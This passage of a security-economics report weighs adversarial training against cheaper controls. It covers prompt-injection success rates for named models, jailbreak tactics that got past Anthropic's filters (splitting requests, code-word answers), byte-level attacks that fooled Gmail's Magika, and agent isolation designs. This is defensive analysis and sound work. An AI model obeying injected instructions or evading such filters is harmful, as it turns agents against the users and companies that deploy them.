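| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna (OpenAI) | 43.9% |

Anthropic tested its own models without extra safeguards and the others through their public services, which may have had some, so its lead could be larger than the table suggests. But the test used known attacks, and Google found that new ones can be much more successful. Anthropic acknowledges this limit of fixed tests and also runs adaptive ones. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no browser attack succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 scenarios. That result seems to apply to Anthropic's own software with its safeguards on, so it doesn't isolate the effect of adversarial training.

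The results also depend heavily on what the agent does. According to VentureBeat, the system card for Claude Opus 4.6 reported no successes in 200 attack attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. A company that wants an agent to use websites therefore can't rely on a score from coding tests.

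Buyers will find it hard to compare suppliers. VentureBeat compared safety documents and found that Anthropic tested four kinds of use and reported results for repeated attempts. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 gave a single score for known attacks on connectors, which link the model to other services. Google had published no prompt-injection results for its Gemini 3 models.

Commenting on the Opus 5 figures, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) wrote in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* that preventing prompt injection is impossible in general, but that developers are getting much better at blocking it in specific cases.

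### When the attacker can try again

A common objection is that a low success rate doesn't help much if the attacker can keep trying. If each attempt succeeds with probability q, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

$$1-(1-q)^n$$

At 1% per attempt, 100 attempts give a 63% chance of success. Even at 0.2%, an attacker reaches a 50% chance after 347 attempts.

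However, the published results show that attempts aren't independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives success rates from Gray Swan for 1, 10 and 100 attempts, and the two 2026 system cards allow similar comparisons.

| Model | One attempt | Repeated attempts | Prediction if independent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% after 10 | 38% |
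| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 63% after 100 | 99% |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface, no safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 | nearly 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% after 15 | 38% |
| Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% after 15 | 3% |

The formula overestimates the danger in every row, probably because some tasks are much easier to attack than others. Suppose an attack succeeds 10% of the time on a tenth of tasks and never works on the rest. The average success rate is 1% per attempt, so the formula predicts that the attacker will succeed on 63% of tasks after 100 attempts, but the actual figure is only about 10%.

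This is only partly reassuring, because a success rate of 63% after 100 attempts is far too high for an agent that can move money. The formula can also underestimate the danger when an attacker learns from failures. Google's attackers used thousands of queries to develop a text that worked on the first try in more than half of new email examples. An attacker can practice this way on his own account, where the victim never sees the failed attempts.

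A lower success rate still has value, but how much depends on the attacker. If a criminal sends one email to each of a million agents, cutting the success rate from 1% to 0.2% reduces the number of victims from 10,000 to 2,000, and the loss falls in proportion. An attacker who wants a particular company's contracts will keep trying, so a lower rate mainly delays him.

That delay is useful if someone is watching. Suppose every failed attempt has a 5% chance of alerting the company, which then blocks the attacker for good. His overall chance of success is

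$$P = \frac{q}{1-(1-q)(1-d)}$$

where d is the chance that a failed attempt raises the alarm. If each attempt succeeds 10% of the time, he has a 69% chance of getting in before the company stops him. If adversarial training reduces the rate to 1%, his chance falls to 17%. Without any detection, he would get in eventually in both cases, assuming independent attempts.

### Why large developers and small companies reach different answers

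A developer with a billion users can spread the cost of adversarial training over all of them. Suppose a programme costs $20 million a year, or two cents per user. If one user in 10,000 would otherwise lose $1,000 to prompt injection each year, users would lose $100 million in total, and a programme that prevents half of those losses would save them $50 million. At the same risk per user, a company's 1,000 users would lose an average of $100 a year in total, and halving that would save them $50.

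Most companies that run their own agents have more at stake than that, but adversarial training still may not be worth its cost. Suppose the retailer from the earlier examples runs an open model instead of buying one from a supplier. With filter A in place, it still expects to lose $200,000 a year to prompt injection. Adversarial training that stopped half of the remaining attacks would save $100,000 a year. If the work took one engineer six months, at $400,000 a year, it would cost $200,000 before any computing costs.

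Adversarial training itself might require little computation. For the largest Pythia model in Howe and colleagues' study, 0.001% of the pretraining computation is about 2 × 10¹⁷ operations, which a chip that performs 100 trillion operations a second could do in about 35 minutes. But this figure comes from a spam classifier, for which every example has a clear right answer. A company that adapts an open model for a similar narrow task has fairly good reason to try adversarial training. To train an agent this way, it would first have to build realistic conversations, simulated tools, an automated attacker and a set of good responses, as Google did.

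Large developers can also reuse that work for each new model, and they see attacks against many customers. A company that adapts an open model has less data, and attackers can download the original model to prepare transfer attacks.

A company can also buy access to a model that its supplier has already trained against attacks. The supplier's price covers the training, so the company only has to pay extra to test the model for its own use. The retailer, for example, could send the agent several hundred malicious emails from a test account, with and without its filter, before choosing between two suppliers.

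## Which cheaper controls can replace adversarial training?

If attackers can't obtain a copy of a company's model, the company can usually replace adversarial training with a cheaper control. It can restrict who uses the model, keep part of the system secret, filter inputs and outputs, or limit the damage a fooled model can do. Many of these controls stop working once an attacker has a copy of the model.

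### Making a classifier harder to probe

Raff and colleagues recommend several changes to the system around a classifier, but they concede that these changes can inconvenience users or create work for staff.

One cheaper control is to restrict who can get predictions. A service can require a credit card or a security key, which an attacker must get past before testing anything. This barrier should be harder to beat than the model, so that it sets the minimum effort for any attack. But it also drives away customers. If a service gains 100,000 customers a year, each worth $20, and a card check drives away 3% of them, the check costs $60,000 a year.

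The service can also reveal less in each answer. An attacker who sees a score fall from 0.97 to 0.95 knows that his last change helped. If the service returns only "match" or "no match", he can't tell whether a change helped until the answer flips, so he normally needs more queries.

Query limits slow those extra queries down. A limit of one query a minute stretches a 10,000-query attack to a week if the attacker has one account, but with 20 accounts he would finish in a little over eight hours. OWASP therefore advises capping total use as well as each user's, and making accounts harder to open, for example with identity checks. Some systems can't limit queries, because a network monitor has to check all traffic and an emergency dispatch system has to handle every call.

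Handwritten rules can protect a model's most expensive decisions. Suppose a bank lets a model approve payments but phones the customer before sending more than $5,000 in a day to a new account. Even a thief who completely fools the model can't send more than that to a new account without the bank phoning the customer. Raff and colleagues point out that people can work out how somebody might get around such a rule by reasoning through it, which they can't do with a model's weights.

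Auditing a random sample of decisions shows the company whether it has a problem worth paying to fix, although the audit itself blocks nothing. If each check takes two minutes, the sample of 3,000 decisions described earlier takes 100 hours. Staff can find more problems by using what they know about customers. Raff and colleagues give the example of a translation service user who seems to live in France but sends text in many language pairs, none of which include French. That user may be copying the model.

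### Signing data against poisoning

Even with adversarial training, a company needs separate protection against poisoning, such as digital signatures. A digital signature is a code that the company computes from each training example and its label, using a secret key. If anyone later changes the example or the label, the code no longer matches. Computing the signatures takes little computing power, and the main work is keeping the key safe.

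With signatures in place, an attacker must either supply correctly labelled pictures that still mislead the model, which requires a stronger attack, or get hired as a labeller and enter wrong labels. The company can counter wrong labels by having several people label each example, although three labellers cost three times as much as one. Both attacks can affect only new data, so the company can go back to an older version.

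A system that learns from the public needs a person to check what it learns. Microsoft's chatbot Tay updated itself without anyone's approval. Raff and colleagues say staff should have selected the incoming data and reviewed each new version before release. They judge that this would have cost little compared with the damage to Microsoft's reputation or the cost of making Tay robust.

### Retraining until the attack is out of date

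Regular retraining can protect a model because an attack takes time to prepare, and the model may have changed by the time the attacker launches it. Many companies already retrain their models regularly, so they may get this protection at no extra cost.

elShehaby and Matrawy (2026), in *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, tested daily retraining. They built three detectors that label network traffic as harmless or malicious. Each day, they retrained the detectors on a random sample of all the data so far, with no attacked examples. The attacker knew everything about the first day's model and used its gradients against that model and the next two versions. These are the accuracies under PGD:

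| Detector | No attack | Current gradients | One-day-old gradients | Two-day-old gradients |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fully connected neural network | 99.7% | 75.0% | 94.6% | 92.9% |
| Convolutional neural network | 99.7% | 58.4% | 93.0% | 97.1% |
| Linear support vector machine | 99.8% | 15.0% | 99.8% | 99.8% |

A gradient attack pushes each input just across the boundary between "malicious" and "harmless". Retraining moves the boundary, so the same push may no longer cross it. The support vector machine, a simple model with a flat boundary, recovered completely after retraining.

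The neural networks recovered less than their accuracy suggests. Before the attack, the fully connected network caught almost all malicious traffic. It missed half when the attacker used current gradients, and it still missed 10% when the gradients were one day old and 14% when they were two days old.

The test covered only three days of one dataset and may overstate how well the method works. A second day of data doubles the training set of a model that started with one day, but after a year, another day adds less than 0.3%, so the decision boundary may hardly move. An attacker with lasting access could also get new gradients after each update. elShehaby and Matrawy expect retraining to have no effect on attacks that use blind changes, such as random padding in network packets, because these don't depend on gradients. They consider blind changes the most practical way to attack such detectors,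 though an unreliable one.

### Choosing a model that is harder to attack

*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS*, by the same two researchers, tests whether a well-chosen network needs any special defence. They attacked about 2,200 configurations of an intrusion detector, with one to five hidden layers and 12 to 123 input features. On average, networks with fewer layers resisted the attacks better, as did those with fewer features, down to about 30.

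Extra features can help an attacker because the changes he makes to each one add up. Suppose a detector adds up its features, each with a weight of 0.1, and the attacker can change every feature by 0.5. With 123 features, he can shift the total by about 6.2, but with 30 he can shift it by only 1.5. Cutting the number of features below 30, however, sometimes made the model easier to attack. The researchers think that a model with only 12 features depends so heavily on each one that even small changes can flip its answer.

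Their best design had one hidden layer, 30 features and ReLU, a function that turns negative numbers inside the network into zero. The strongest attack, which could change each feature by about half a standard deviation, succeeded less than 30% of the time. Attacks succeeded more than 50% and 60% of the time on adversarially trained networks with four and five hidden layers and all 123 features. The small network trained in 8 seconds, while the large ones took 26 and 37 seconds even without adversarial training.

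About 90 of every 10,000 alarms raised by the small network were false, compared with 4 and 39 for the two large networks. Analysts who have to investigate each alarm would notice the difference.

The comparison also changes both the size of the network and the defence. Nobody adversarially trained the small network, so the study can't show that adversarial training adds nothing to a good design. Part of the advantage may not be real robustness. The researchers attribute ReLU's good results to gradient masking, in which zeros inside the network hide the direction that would raise the loss. The weak points may still exist, and an attacker could look for them by random search or with a transfer attack from a network that uses a different activation function. A company should still try a smaller model before paying for adversarial training, but it should test that model with attacks that don't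 use its gradients.

### How Gmail protected its file-type model

Gmail handles too many attachments to run its most advanced malware scanners on all of them. A model called Magika helps identify each file's type, so that a PDF, for example, goes to the scanner for PDFs. Google says Magika's accuracy lets it scan 11% more files with specialised AI scanners. Google also published the weights that Gmail was using, so anyone could mount a white-box attack on the model.

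Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, attacked Magika with Gmail's permission. They adapted GCG, a gradient-guided search that other researchers use against language models, to change a few bytes in parts of a file that don't affect how it works. The file stays just as dangerous, but Magika misidentifies its type and sends it to the wrong scanner. In tests on seven common file formats, changing 13 bytes caused this error in 90% of cases.

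The researchers also got a malicious PDF through Gmail's whole system to a second account of their own. To do this, they had to pick malware that popular antivirus programs missed and get past Gmail's separate file name checks.

Computing gradients was the easy way to attack this system. Hiding what malware does from a specialised scanner usually takes laborious work, while misleading the model in front of the scanner took a known algorithm and a few bytes. Apruzzese and colleagues found that real attackers prefer simple methods, but a gradient attack can become one of them when a company publishes its model's weights. The attackers here were researchers, though, and they report no criminal who had done the same.

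Nasr and colleagues then looked for a way to give Gmail a private model that would resist attacks on the published one. They assumed that an attacker could download Magika's code, collect similar files, train substitute models and search for a change to a file that fools all of them at once. A change that fools a hundred models probably exploits something the private model also learned, rather than a quirk of one model. Several plausible defences failed against this attacker.

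| Defence | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| Retraining from a new random start | With one substitute, 10-byte attacks succeeded 35% of the time; with many, almost as often as attacks on the private model itself |
| Using a different network design | Attacks from one substitute succeeded less often, but a varied group of substitutes did better |
| Reading different parts of each file | Attackers with up to 4,096 substitutes succeeded more than 90% of the time |
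| Adversarial training | Success rose to nearly 100% once attackers changed more bytes than in training |
| Giving the published model different gradients | Attackers got around it by training more models in the same way |

The result for retraining is less encouraging than the one for intrusion detectors, where the attacker reused old gradients and trained no substitute models. A company that relies on retraining should therefore test it against an attacker who trains substitute models.

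Adversarial training was also the only one of these defences that clearly reduced the model's accuracy on ordinary files, from 99% to 97% after training on 10-byte attacks and to below 90% after training on 15-byte attacks. In a million files, errors would rise from 10,000 to 30,000 in the first case and to more than 100,000 in the second. A malware author could still change more bytes than the model was trained on, such as 20, because most common file formats leave room to change more than 1,000.

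In the defence that worked, Gmail scrambles each file before the private model reads it, during both training and use. It applies one round of AES, a standard encryption method, to each 16-byte block, using a secret key. An attacker without the key can't tell how changing a byte will change what the model reads, and substitute models trained with other keys learn different patterns.

Gmail doesn't use full encryption because it would make the model too sensitive to small differences. Changing a single bit would alter the whole scrambled block, so two nearly identical blocks would look unrelated. One round spreads each change less far, so similar blocks still look partly alike and the model can learn from them. Accuracy fell sharply with more rounds, and it also fell when the scrambling of each block depended on the block before it.

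The scrambling takes less than a microsecond per file, or under 17 minutes of processor time for a billion files. Google also has to train a private model, keep the key secret and maintain two versions of Magika.

Nasr and colleagues tested the defence against an attacker with 512 substitute models, each trained with a different key. He succeeded 20% of the time when he changed 50 bytes. This isn't directly comparable with the 90% success rate at 13 bytes, because that attacker had the weights of the model he was attacking. Some of the remaining successes may be ordinary errors, since changing many bytes at random also sometimes fools the model. An attacker who queried the private model directly to find weaknesses did better than the one with substitutes.

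The aim was only to stop Magika from being the weakest part of Gmail's malware detection. Once it is easier to disguise malware from the scanner than to trick Magika into misrouting the file, making Magika more robust adds no protection. Meeting this goal is much cheaper than building a model that nobody can fool, and a company can check whether it has done so by comparing the effort each attack takes.

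Scrambling may not work for other models. File types differ so much that a model can still tell them apart afterward, but an X-ray classifier depends on faint details that scrambling might destroy. Nasr and colleagues leave this question for later research.

### Filters around a language model

The operator of a language model can use separate classifiers to check requests and answers. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that Anthropic built to stop jailbreaks that seek help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The developers write a list of permitted and forbidden topics, called a constitution. A language model generates example requests and answers for each topic, and the developers translate and reword them and add known jailbreaks. They then fine-tune one classifier to check requests and another to check each answer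 as it appears, so the system can stop it partway through.

The developers also had a language model invent new jailbreaks for the training data. This is a form of adversarial training, but only the filter goes through it, not the model it guards. Training the filter is a smaller job because it only has to decide whether something is allowed, and the developers can update it without risking the main model's other abilities.

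In automated tests, the model with filters refused more than 95% of jailbreaks that the filters hadn't seen in training, compared with 14% for the model without filters. The filters added 23.7% to the computation needed to run the model and raised the share of real users' requests that it refused by 0.38 percentage points. For a service with a million requests a day, that is 3,800 more refusals, most of them probably mistakes.

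Human attackers had also tested an earlier, stricter version. Anthropic invited 405 people and offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that worked on all ten of its test questions. After an estimated 3,000 hours or more, nobody had got all ten answers at even half the detail that an unguarded model gives. One reported jailbreak seemed to succeed, but it relied on a bug that let up to 128 tokens through after the filter had flagged an answer. A company that buys a filter should therefore test the software around it too.

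*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two weaknesses Anthropic later found. Some attackers split a forbidden request into harmless-looking pieces. Others got the model to answer in code words that seemed innocent to a filter that saw only the answer. Anthropic replaced the two filters with one that reads the answer together with the request. Testers found 2 serious vulnerabilities in 226,000 queries, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the older design, or about half the rate. But the new filter cost about 50% more to run.

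Anthropic then reduced the cost in two ways. First, it added a small classifier that checks every exchange and passes only the suspicious ones, about 10% of the total, to the large classifier. If the small classifier costs a third as much as the large one, the pair costs about 43% (33% + 10%) of what the large one would cost alone. The small classifier can raise many false alarms without blocking anybody, because the large one makes the final decision.

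The bigger saving came from probes. A probe computes a weighted sum of numbers that the main model has already produced while writing its answer, so it adds almost no computation. In the final system, one probe checks every exchange, and a second probe works with an ordinary classifier to check the suspicious ones. This costs less than a fortieth as much as the filter that read every exchange in full. If the 2025 filters added 23.7% to the cost of running a model, the 2026 system would add about 0.9%. It flagged 0.05% of requests in real traffic.

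In more than 1,700 hours of testing, nobody found a jailbreak that got fully detailed answers to all eight of the new test questions. These are Anthropic's results for its own product. Experts outside the reward programme found such jailbreaks for the two-stage version without probes, although they needed automated tools and a lot of effort.

An attacker who disguises a request well enough to get past a filter may also get a worse answer. When Cunningham and colleagues applied two such disguises to a set of difficult science questions, the model's accuracy fell from 74.2% to 49% with one and 32.3% with the other. That gap suggests that attackers could find disguises that reduce accuracy less.

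Filters are better suited to forbidden topics than to prompt injection. Instructions for making a nerve agent are dangerous whoever asks for them. But "Send the contract to this address" is an ordinary request when it comes from an employee and an attack when it comes from a stranger's email, so a filter that checks only the text can't always distinguish the two.

### Limiting what a fooled agent can do

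An agent's designer can instead keep untrusted text away from the part of the system that decides what to do. In a design called CaMeL, one language model reads only the user's request and writes a fixed plan. A second model, which can't use tools, reads the untrusted text and extracts what the plan needs. Ordinary software carries out the plan, tracks where each piece of data came from, and checks each action against rules.

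Suppose an employee tells the retailer's agent, "Find the delivery date in the supplier's email and send it to Anna." The plan has three steps: find the email, extract the date and send it to Anna. If the email also contains an order to forward a contract to a stranger, the order may fool the second model, but that model can't add a fourth step. The software can also check that the model's answer is a date. Isolation protects the agent's actions, but an attacker can still supply false information, such as the wrong date.

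This design can't handle tasks in which the email determines the next step, such as "do whatever the finance department asks in this message". The retailer can estimate the loss from its records. If 8% of 50,000 tasks a year are like this, and an employee needs five minutes to do each one by hand, isolation adds about 333 hours of work a year, plus the engineering and the extra model calls.

Permission limits are simpler, because they remove abilities the agent doesn't need. If the retailer's agent only summarises emails, it shouldn't be able to send any. Logins alone aren't enough, because an agent that obeys a stranger's instructions still has valid credentials, as OWASP points out. The credentials should therefore allow only certain operations and expire quickly. OWASP also recommends capping the number of actions per session, with tighter caps for agents that read untrusted content. If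 an agent normally sends 20 emails a day, a cap of 30 would stop an attacker from using it to send thousands, but it wouldn't stop the attacker from emailing a single contract.

The system can ask a person for approval before it takes an action that nobody can undo. The staff time this requires depends on how often the system asks. Suppose the agent takes 10,000 actions a day and each approval takes 15 seconds. Approving everything would take about 42 hours of staff time a day, while approving only the 2% that send data to new addresses or change payment details would take 50 minutes. Asking less often may also improve each check, because employees who approve thousands of harmless actions tend to stop reading them.

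### When the attacker holds the model

Logins, query limits and less detailed answers do nothing against an attacker who has a copy of the model, because he can test his attack on the copy as often as he likes and then use it once on the real system. Retraining the model helps only until he gets the new version, and it helps less if he can train a good substitute for it. Gmail's scrambling still works if he has the published model, but fails if he has both the private model and the key.

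A filter can stop an attacker only if he has to use the company's service. He can prepare a jailbreak on a copy of the model, but he still has to get past the filter to use it on the service. If he runs the copy himself, he can leave the filter out, so filters can't stop anyone from misusing a model whose weights are public.

Permission limits, human confirmation and isolation still protect the company's own agent, because they don't rely on the model being hard to fool. Payment rules on a bank's servers still work for the same reason. An antivirus program on a customer's computer has fewer reliable controls besides its model, since the attacker can study its local rules too.

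| Control | Attack it addresses | Main cost | Who can apply it | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sign-up barriers | Black-box evasion, model copying | Lost customers | Whoever runs the service | Stolen or fake accounts |
| Query limits and less detailed answers | Black-box evasion, model copying | Inconvenience for heavy users | Whoever runs the service | Transfer attacks, multiple accounts |
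| Handwritten rules | Evasion | Staff time, delays for honest customers | Whoever acts on the model's answers | Attackers can stay just within a known rule |
| Random audits | None directly, but they reveal evasion | Labour | Anyone who can see the decisions | Can miss rare attacks |
| Signed training data | Tampering with stored data | Protecting the keys | Whoever trains the model | Data that was malicious before signing |
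| Frequent retraining | Attacks built on an old version | Training and testing each version | Whoever trains the model | Groups of substitutes, blind changes |
| Smaller model with fewer features | Gradient-based evasion | More false alarms | Whoever trains the model | May only hide the gradients |
| Secret scrambling of inputs | Transfer attacks from a published model | A private model and a secret key | Whoever trains and runs the model | Theft of the model and key, direct queries |
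| Input and output classifiers | Jailbreaks, some prompt injection | About 1% to 24% more computation, wrong refusals | Whoever runs the model; probes need its internal numbers | New disguises |
| Isolation of untrusted text | Prompt injection that triggers actions | Lost tasks, engineering | Whoever builds the agent | False information in the text |
| Permission limits | Harmful actions by a fooled agent | Tasks the agent can no longer do | Whoever deploys the agent | Harm through permitted actions |
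| Human confirmation | Irreversible actions by a fooled agent | Staff time, delay | Whoever deploys the agent | People approve without reading |

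## When do the benefits of adversarial training exceed its cost?

Adversarial training is worth paying for when the attacks it stops would have cost more than the extra mistakes it causes on ordinary inputs and the extra expense of building and maintaining the model combined. For most systems, this depends on how often attackers strike and how much a successful attack costs, both of which vary far more between companies than the price of training does.

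### A simple break-even

Raff and colleagues compare the expected cost per prediction of an ordinary model and a robust one. A is the ordinary model's accuracy, z is the accuracy the robust model gives up, and p is the attack rate. An ordinary error costs c_n, and an error caused by an attack costs c_a. They assume that every attack on the ordinary model succeeds. Attacks on the robust model achieve nothing, so it gets attacked inputs wrong only as often as any others. If training is free, the two models are equally good when

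$$c_n(1-p)(1-A) + c_a\,p \;=\; c_n(1-p)(1-A+z) + c_a\,p\,(1-A+z)$$

If both kinds of error cost the same, this simplifies to z = Ap, and the robust model is better only if z is less than Ap. In Raff and colleagues' example, the ordinary model is 95% accurate and 1% of predictions are attacks. The robust model can then give up at most 0.95 percentage points of accuracy, which leaves it at 94.05%. At that accuracy, both models make 595 errors in 10,000 predictions. The ordinary model makes 495 of its errors on the 9,900 ordinary inputs and the other 100 on the attacks, all of which fool it.

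Few image classifiers would benefit enough from adversarial training to justify its expense. Robust CIFAR-10 models lose an average of 7.9 percentage points of accuracy on normal inputs compared with ordinary models of the same design. With that loss, more than 8% of inputs would have to be attacks for the training to be worthwhile.

However, the two kinds of error rarely cost the same. Raff and colleagues give the example of a loan that a model approves by mistake. An ordinary borrower may return the money, or a court can order it, but a criminal may already have moved it to a country that won't cooperate. For unequal costs, the first equation gives

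$$z \;<\; \frac{p\,c_a\,A}{p\,c_a + (1-p)\,c_n}$$

| Cost of a successful attack compared with an ordinary error | Largest acceptable loss of accuracy | Lowest acceptable accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The same | 0.95 points | 94.05% |
| 10 times as high | 8.7 points | 86.3% |
| 100 times as high | 47.7 points | 47.3% |

These figures again assume 95% accuracy and a 1% attack rate. If only one input in 10,000 is an attack instead, the hundredfold cost justifies losing at most about 0.94 percentage points of accuracy.

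### Errors in the published equations

Raff and colleagues' first equation is sound, but the next two contain mistakes. Rearranging the first one correctly gives

$$p\,c_a\,z + c_n\,z = p\,(c_a A + c_n z)$$

The published version has c_n instead of c_n z on the left. With equal costs, that version would require Ap = 1, so a model with 95% accuracy would break even only if 105% of its inputs were attacks. The published result for equal costs, z = Ap, follows from the correct version, so the error affects nothing else.

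The third equation adds D_R, the robustness premium. It subtracts the cost of successful attacks on the robust model when it should add it, as if those attacks saved the company money. It also adds the whole premium to the cost of a single prediction. With both mistakes corrected, and N standing for the number of predictions the premium pays for, the break-even is

$$c_n(1-p)(1-A) + c_a\,p \;=\; \frac{D_R}{N} + (1-A+z)\,\big[c_n(1-p) + c_a\,p\big]$$

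If every error costs the same amount c, the robust model is worth building when

$$c \;>\; \frac{D_R}{N\,(Ap - z)}$$

provided that z is smaller than Ap. Otherwise the robust model makes more errors in total, and no price per error can justify it.

Dividing the training premium by N, the number of predictions a year, greatly lowers the error cost at which adversarial training is worthwhile. The company in the earlier example would pay a premium of $320,000 a year for ten-step training. Suppose its model makes 10 million predictions a year with 95% accuracy, 1% of inputs are attacks, and adversarial training lowers accuracy by half a percentage point. The robust model is then worth building if an error costs more than about $7. Without dividing by N, the threshold would be $71 million per error.

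Raff and colleagues also write that a robust model brings the greatest benefit when the standard model is least accurate, but their own equation implies the opposite. With equal costs, the benefit per prediction is c(Ap − z), which rises with the standard model's accuracy, A. At a 1% attack rate, attacks cause 95 extra errors in 10,000 predictions if the standard model is 95% accurate, but only 60 if it is 60% accurate, because it would have got the other 40 attacked inputs wrong anyway. Raff and colleagues use their claim to support their advice that most companies shouldn't build robust models. Low attack rates can justify that advice instead.

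### When the defence is imperfect

Real attacks sometimes fail against ordinary models and sometimes succeed against robust ones. Let s₀ be the share of attacked inputs that the ordinary model gets wrong, and s₁ the share that the adversarially trained model gets wrong. The company should pay for adversarial training if

$$N\,\big[\,p\,c_a\,(s_0 - s_1) - (1-p)\,c_n\,z\,\big] \;>\; D_R$$

The first term is the loss from attacks that the training prevents, and the second is the cost of extra mistakes on ordinary inputs. Setting s₀ to 1 and s₁ to 1 − A + z recovers Raff and colleagues' model. If a defence also makes each prediction more expensive, for example by running two classifiers, D_R should include that expense.

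Samsinger, Merkle and colleagues (2021), in *When Should You Defend Your Classifier*, had already worked out the case in which all errors cost the same and training is free. A company should then leave its model undefended if the attack rate is at or below

$$\frac{z}{z + (s_0 - s_1)}$$

For the CIFAR-10 models of Mądry and colleagues, this threshold is about 17%. The "free" method of Shafahi and colleagues trains on each batch several times. Among their models, the ordinary one makes the fewest errors when the attack rate is below about 10%. Between 10% and 30%, a model trained with two repeats does best, although its robust accuracy is only 34%. Above 30%, the more robust model with eight repeats does best. If a successful attack cost 100 times as much as an ordinary error, those two thresholds would fall to about 0.1% and 0.4%. A company that expects few attacks may therefore do best with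 a mild form of adversarial training.

Security researchers have long made similar comparisons for intrusion detectors. *Evaluation of Intrusion Detection Systems* uses an expected-cost metric to balance missed intrusions against false alarms. *The Value of Intrusion Detection Systems in Information Technology Security Architecture* treats the rates of these two errors as decisive for whether a detector is worth having.

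The following example uses invented numbers. A payment company's model makes 10 million decisions a year, and one in 10,000 involves an attack. A successful attack costs $500 and an ordinary mistake costs $1. Adversarial training would reduce the attack success rate from 80% to 30%. It would therefore stop 500 more of the 1,000 yearly attacks and save $250,000 a year.

| Accuracy lost (z) | Extra ordinary mistakes | Benefit before paying the premium |
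| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 point | 99,990 | $150,010 |
| 2 points | 199,980 | $50,020 |
| 2.5 points | 249,975 | $25 |
| 3 points | 299,970 | −$49,970 |

At a loss of 2 points, the training is worthwhile if the premium is below about $50,000 a year. The single-step method in the earlier example has a premium of $64,000, so it would be too expensive. At a loss of 2.5 points, almost any premium is too high.

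The company therefore has to measure z precisely. Suppose it tests both models on 10,000 ordinary payments and finds that exactly one model is right in 4% of cases. The estimate of z then has a margin of error of about 0.4 percentage points, which is worth $39,000 a year. With 100,000 test payments, the margin falls to about $12,000 a year.

### After cheaper controls

The calculation above assumes that the company has no other protection. If it already uses a cheaper control, s₀ should be the success rate with that control alone, and s₁ the rate with both that control and adversarial training.

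Suppose the payment company first buys a filter that stops 60% of the attacks that would otherwise succeed, reducing successful attacks from 800 to 320 a year. The value of adding adversarial training then depends on how many of the same attacks both controls would stop.

| Situation | Further attacks stopped | Loss prevented | Largest acceptable z, before the premium |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No filter | 500 | $250,000 | 2.5 points |
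| Filter, with as little overlap as possible | 320 | $160,000 | 1.6 points |
| Filter, failing independently | 200 | $100,000 | 1.0 point |
| Filter, with as much overlap as possible | 20 | $10,000 | 0.1 points |

If adversarial training lowers accuracy by 2 points, the added mistakes on ordinary inputs cost $199,980. With the filter in place, adversarial training therefore loses money even if its overlap with the filter is as small as possible.

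An identity check at sign-up reduces p, and a limit on the size of each payment reduces c_a. If the limit cut the loss per theft from $500 to $100, adversarial training would prevent only $50,000 of loss, even without the filter.

### An internal classifier

In an invented example, a factory uses a camera and a classifier to check 5 million parts a year for defects, and nobody outside the factory can send images to the classifier. A wrong answer costs $20 whether or not somebody caused it on purpose, because a bad part gets packed either way. Adversarial training would reduce attack success by 50 percentage points and accuracy by 2.

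Since all errors cost the same, Samsinger and colleagues' threshold applies, and here it is 3.8%. If staff check about 80 random decisions and find no attacks, assuming they would recognise one, the factory can be 95% confident that the attack rate is below the threshold. It can then reject adversarial training without estimating its cost.

A larger audit would only make the answer clearer. Even if one part in 1,000 were an attack, training would prevent $50,000 in losses but cause ordinary mistakes costing about $2 million.

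### A malware detector on customers' computers

Attackers can test malware on their own copy of an antivirus product, so cheaper controls do little to reduce s₀.

The detector studied by Tsingenopoulos and colleagues is a favourable case. Before hardening, attackers could often evade it with as few as 10 changes to a report that had about 1,000 entries on average. Training on feasible changes reduced the attackers' success rate from 73.8% to 0%, and accuracy on unaltered files rose slightly. If z is zero or less, the second term of the formula disappears. Suppose the work takes two engineers all year, at $800,000, and each infection costs customers $1,000 (both figures are invented). If the company cares about its customers' losses as much as its own, the training is worthwhile when attackers attempt more than about 1,080 such evasions a year across all customers. At the same expense, training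 on gradient-based changes, which reduced the success rate only to 72.2%, would be worthwhile only above 50,000 attempts a year.

Small losses of accuracy matter more here than you might expect from the formula's c_n, because missing ordinary malware does the same damage as missing altered malware. In the study by Lucas and colleagues, training a detector against the code-movement attack cut the attack's success rate from 90% to 5%, but the detector also caught 0.6 to 1.1 percentage points less unaltered malware. The training therefore reduces infections only if attackers have altered more than about 0.7% to 1.3% of all malware in this way. A vendor can look for such alterations in the samples its customers send in.

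Tsingenopoulos and colleagues call adversarial training essential in any security-critical field where attackers are expected. Their experiments support the part of the formula on attack success and accuracy. They didn't measure how often criminals make these changes or what an infection costs, so the vendor has to supply those numbers.

### An agent with many users

Researchers have begun to measure p for agents that read web pages. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses for hidden or visible instructions to AI systems and confirmed them on 9,676 pages, or about one in 124,000. Many were harmless, and the most common template told the model to return random numbers. The search relied on known phrases, so it would have missed injections with unusual wording.

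Khodayari and colleagues also tested whether 13 models obeyed such instructions when summarising a page. Smaller models obeyed up to 8% of the time when given plain text, but compliance was between 0.2% and 1.1% when the input kept the page's structure. Keeping the structure is therefore another cheap control that reduces s₀.

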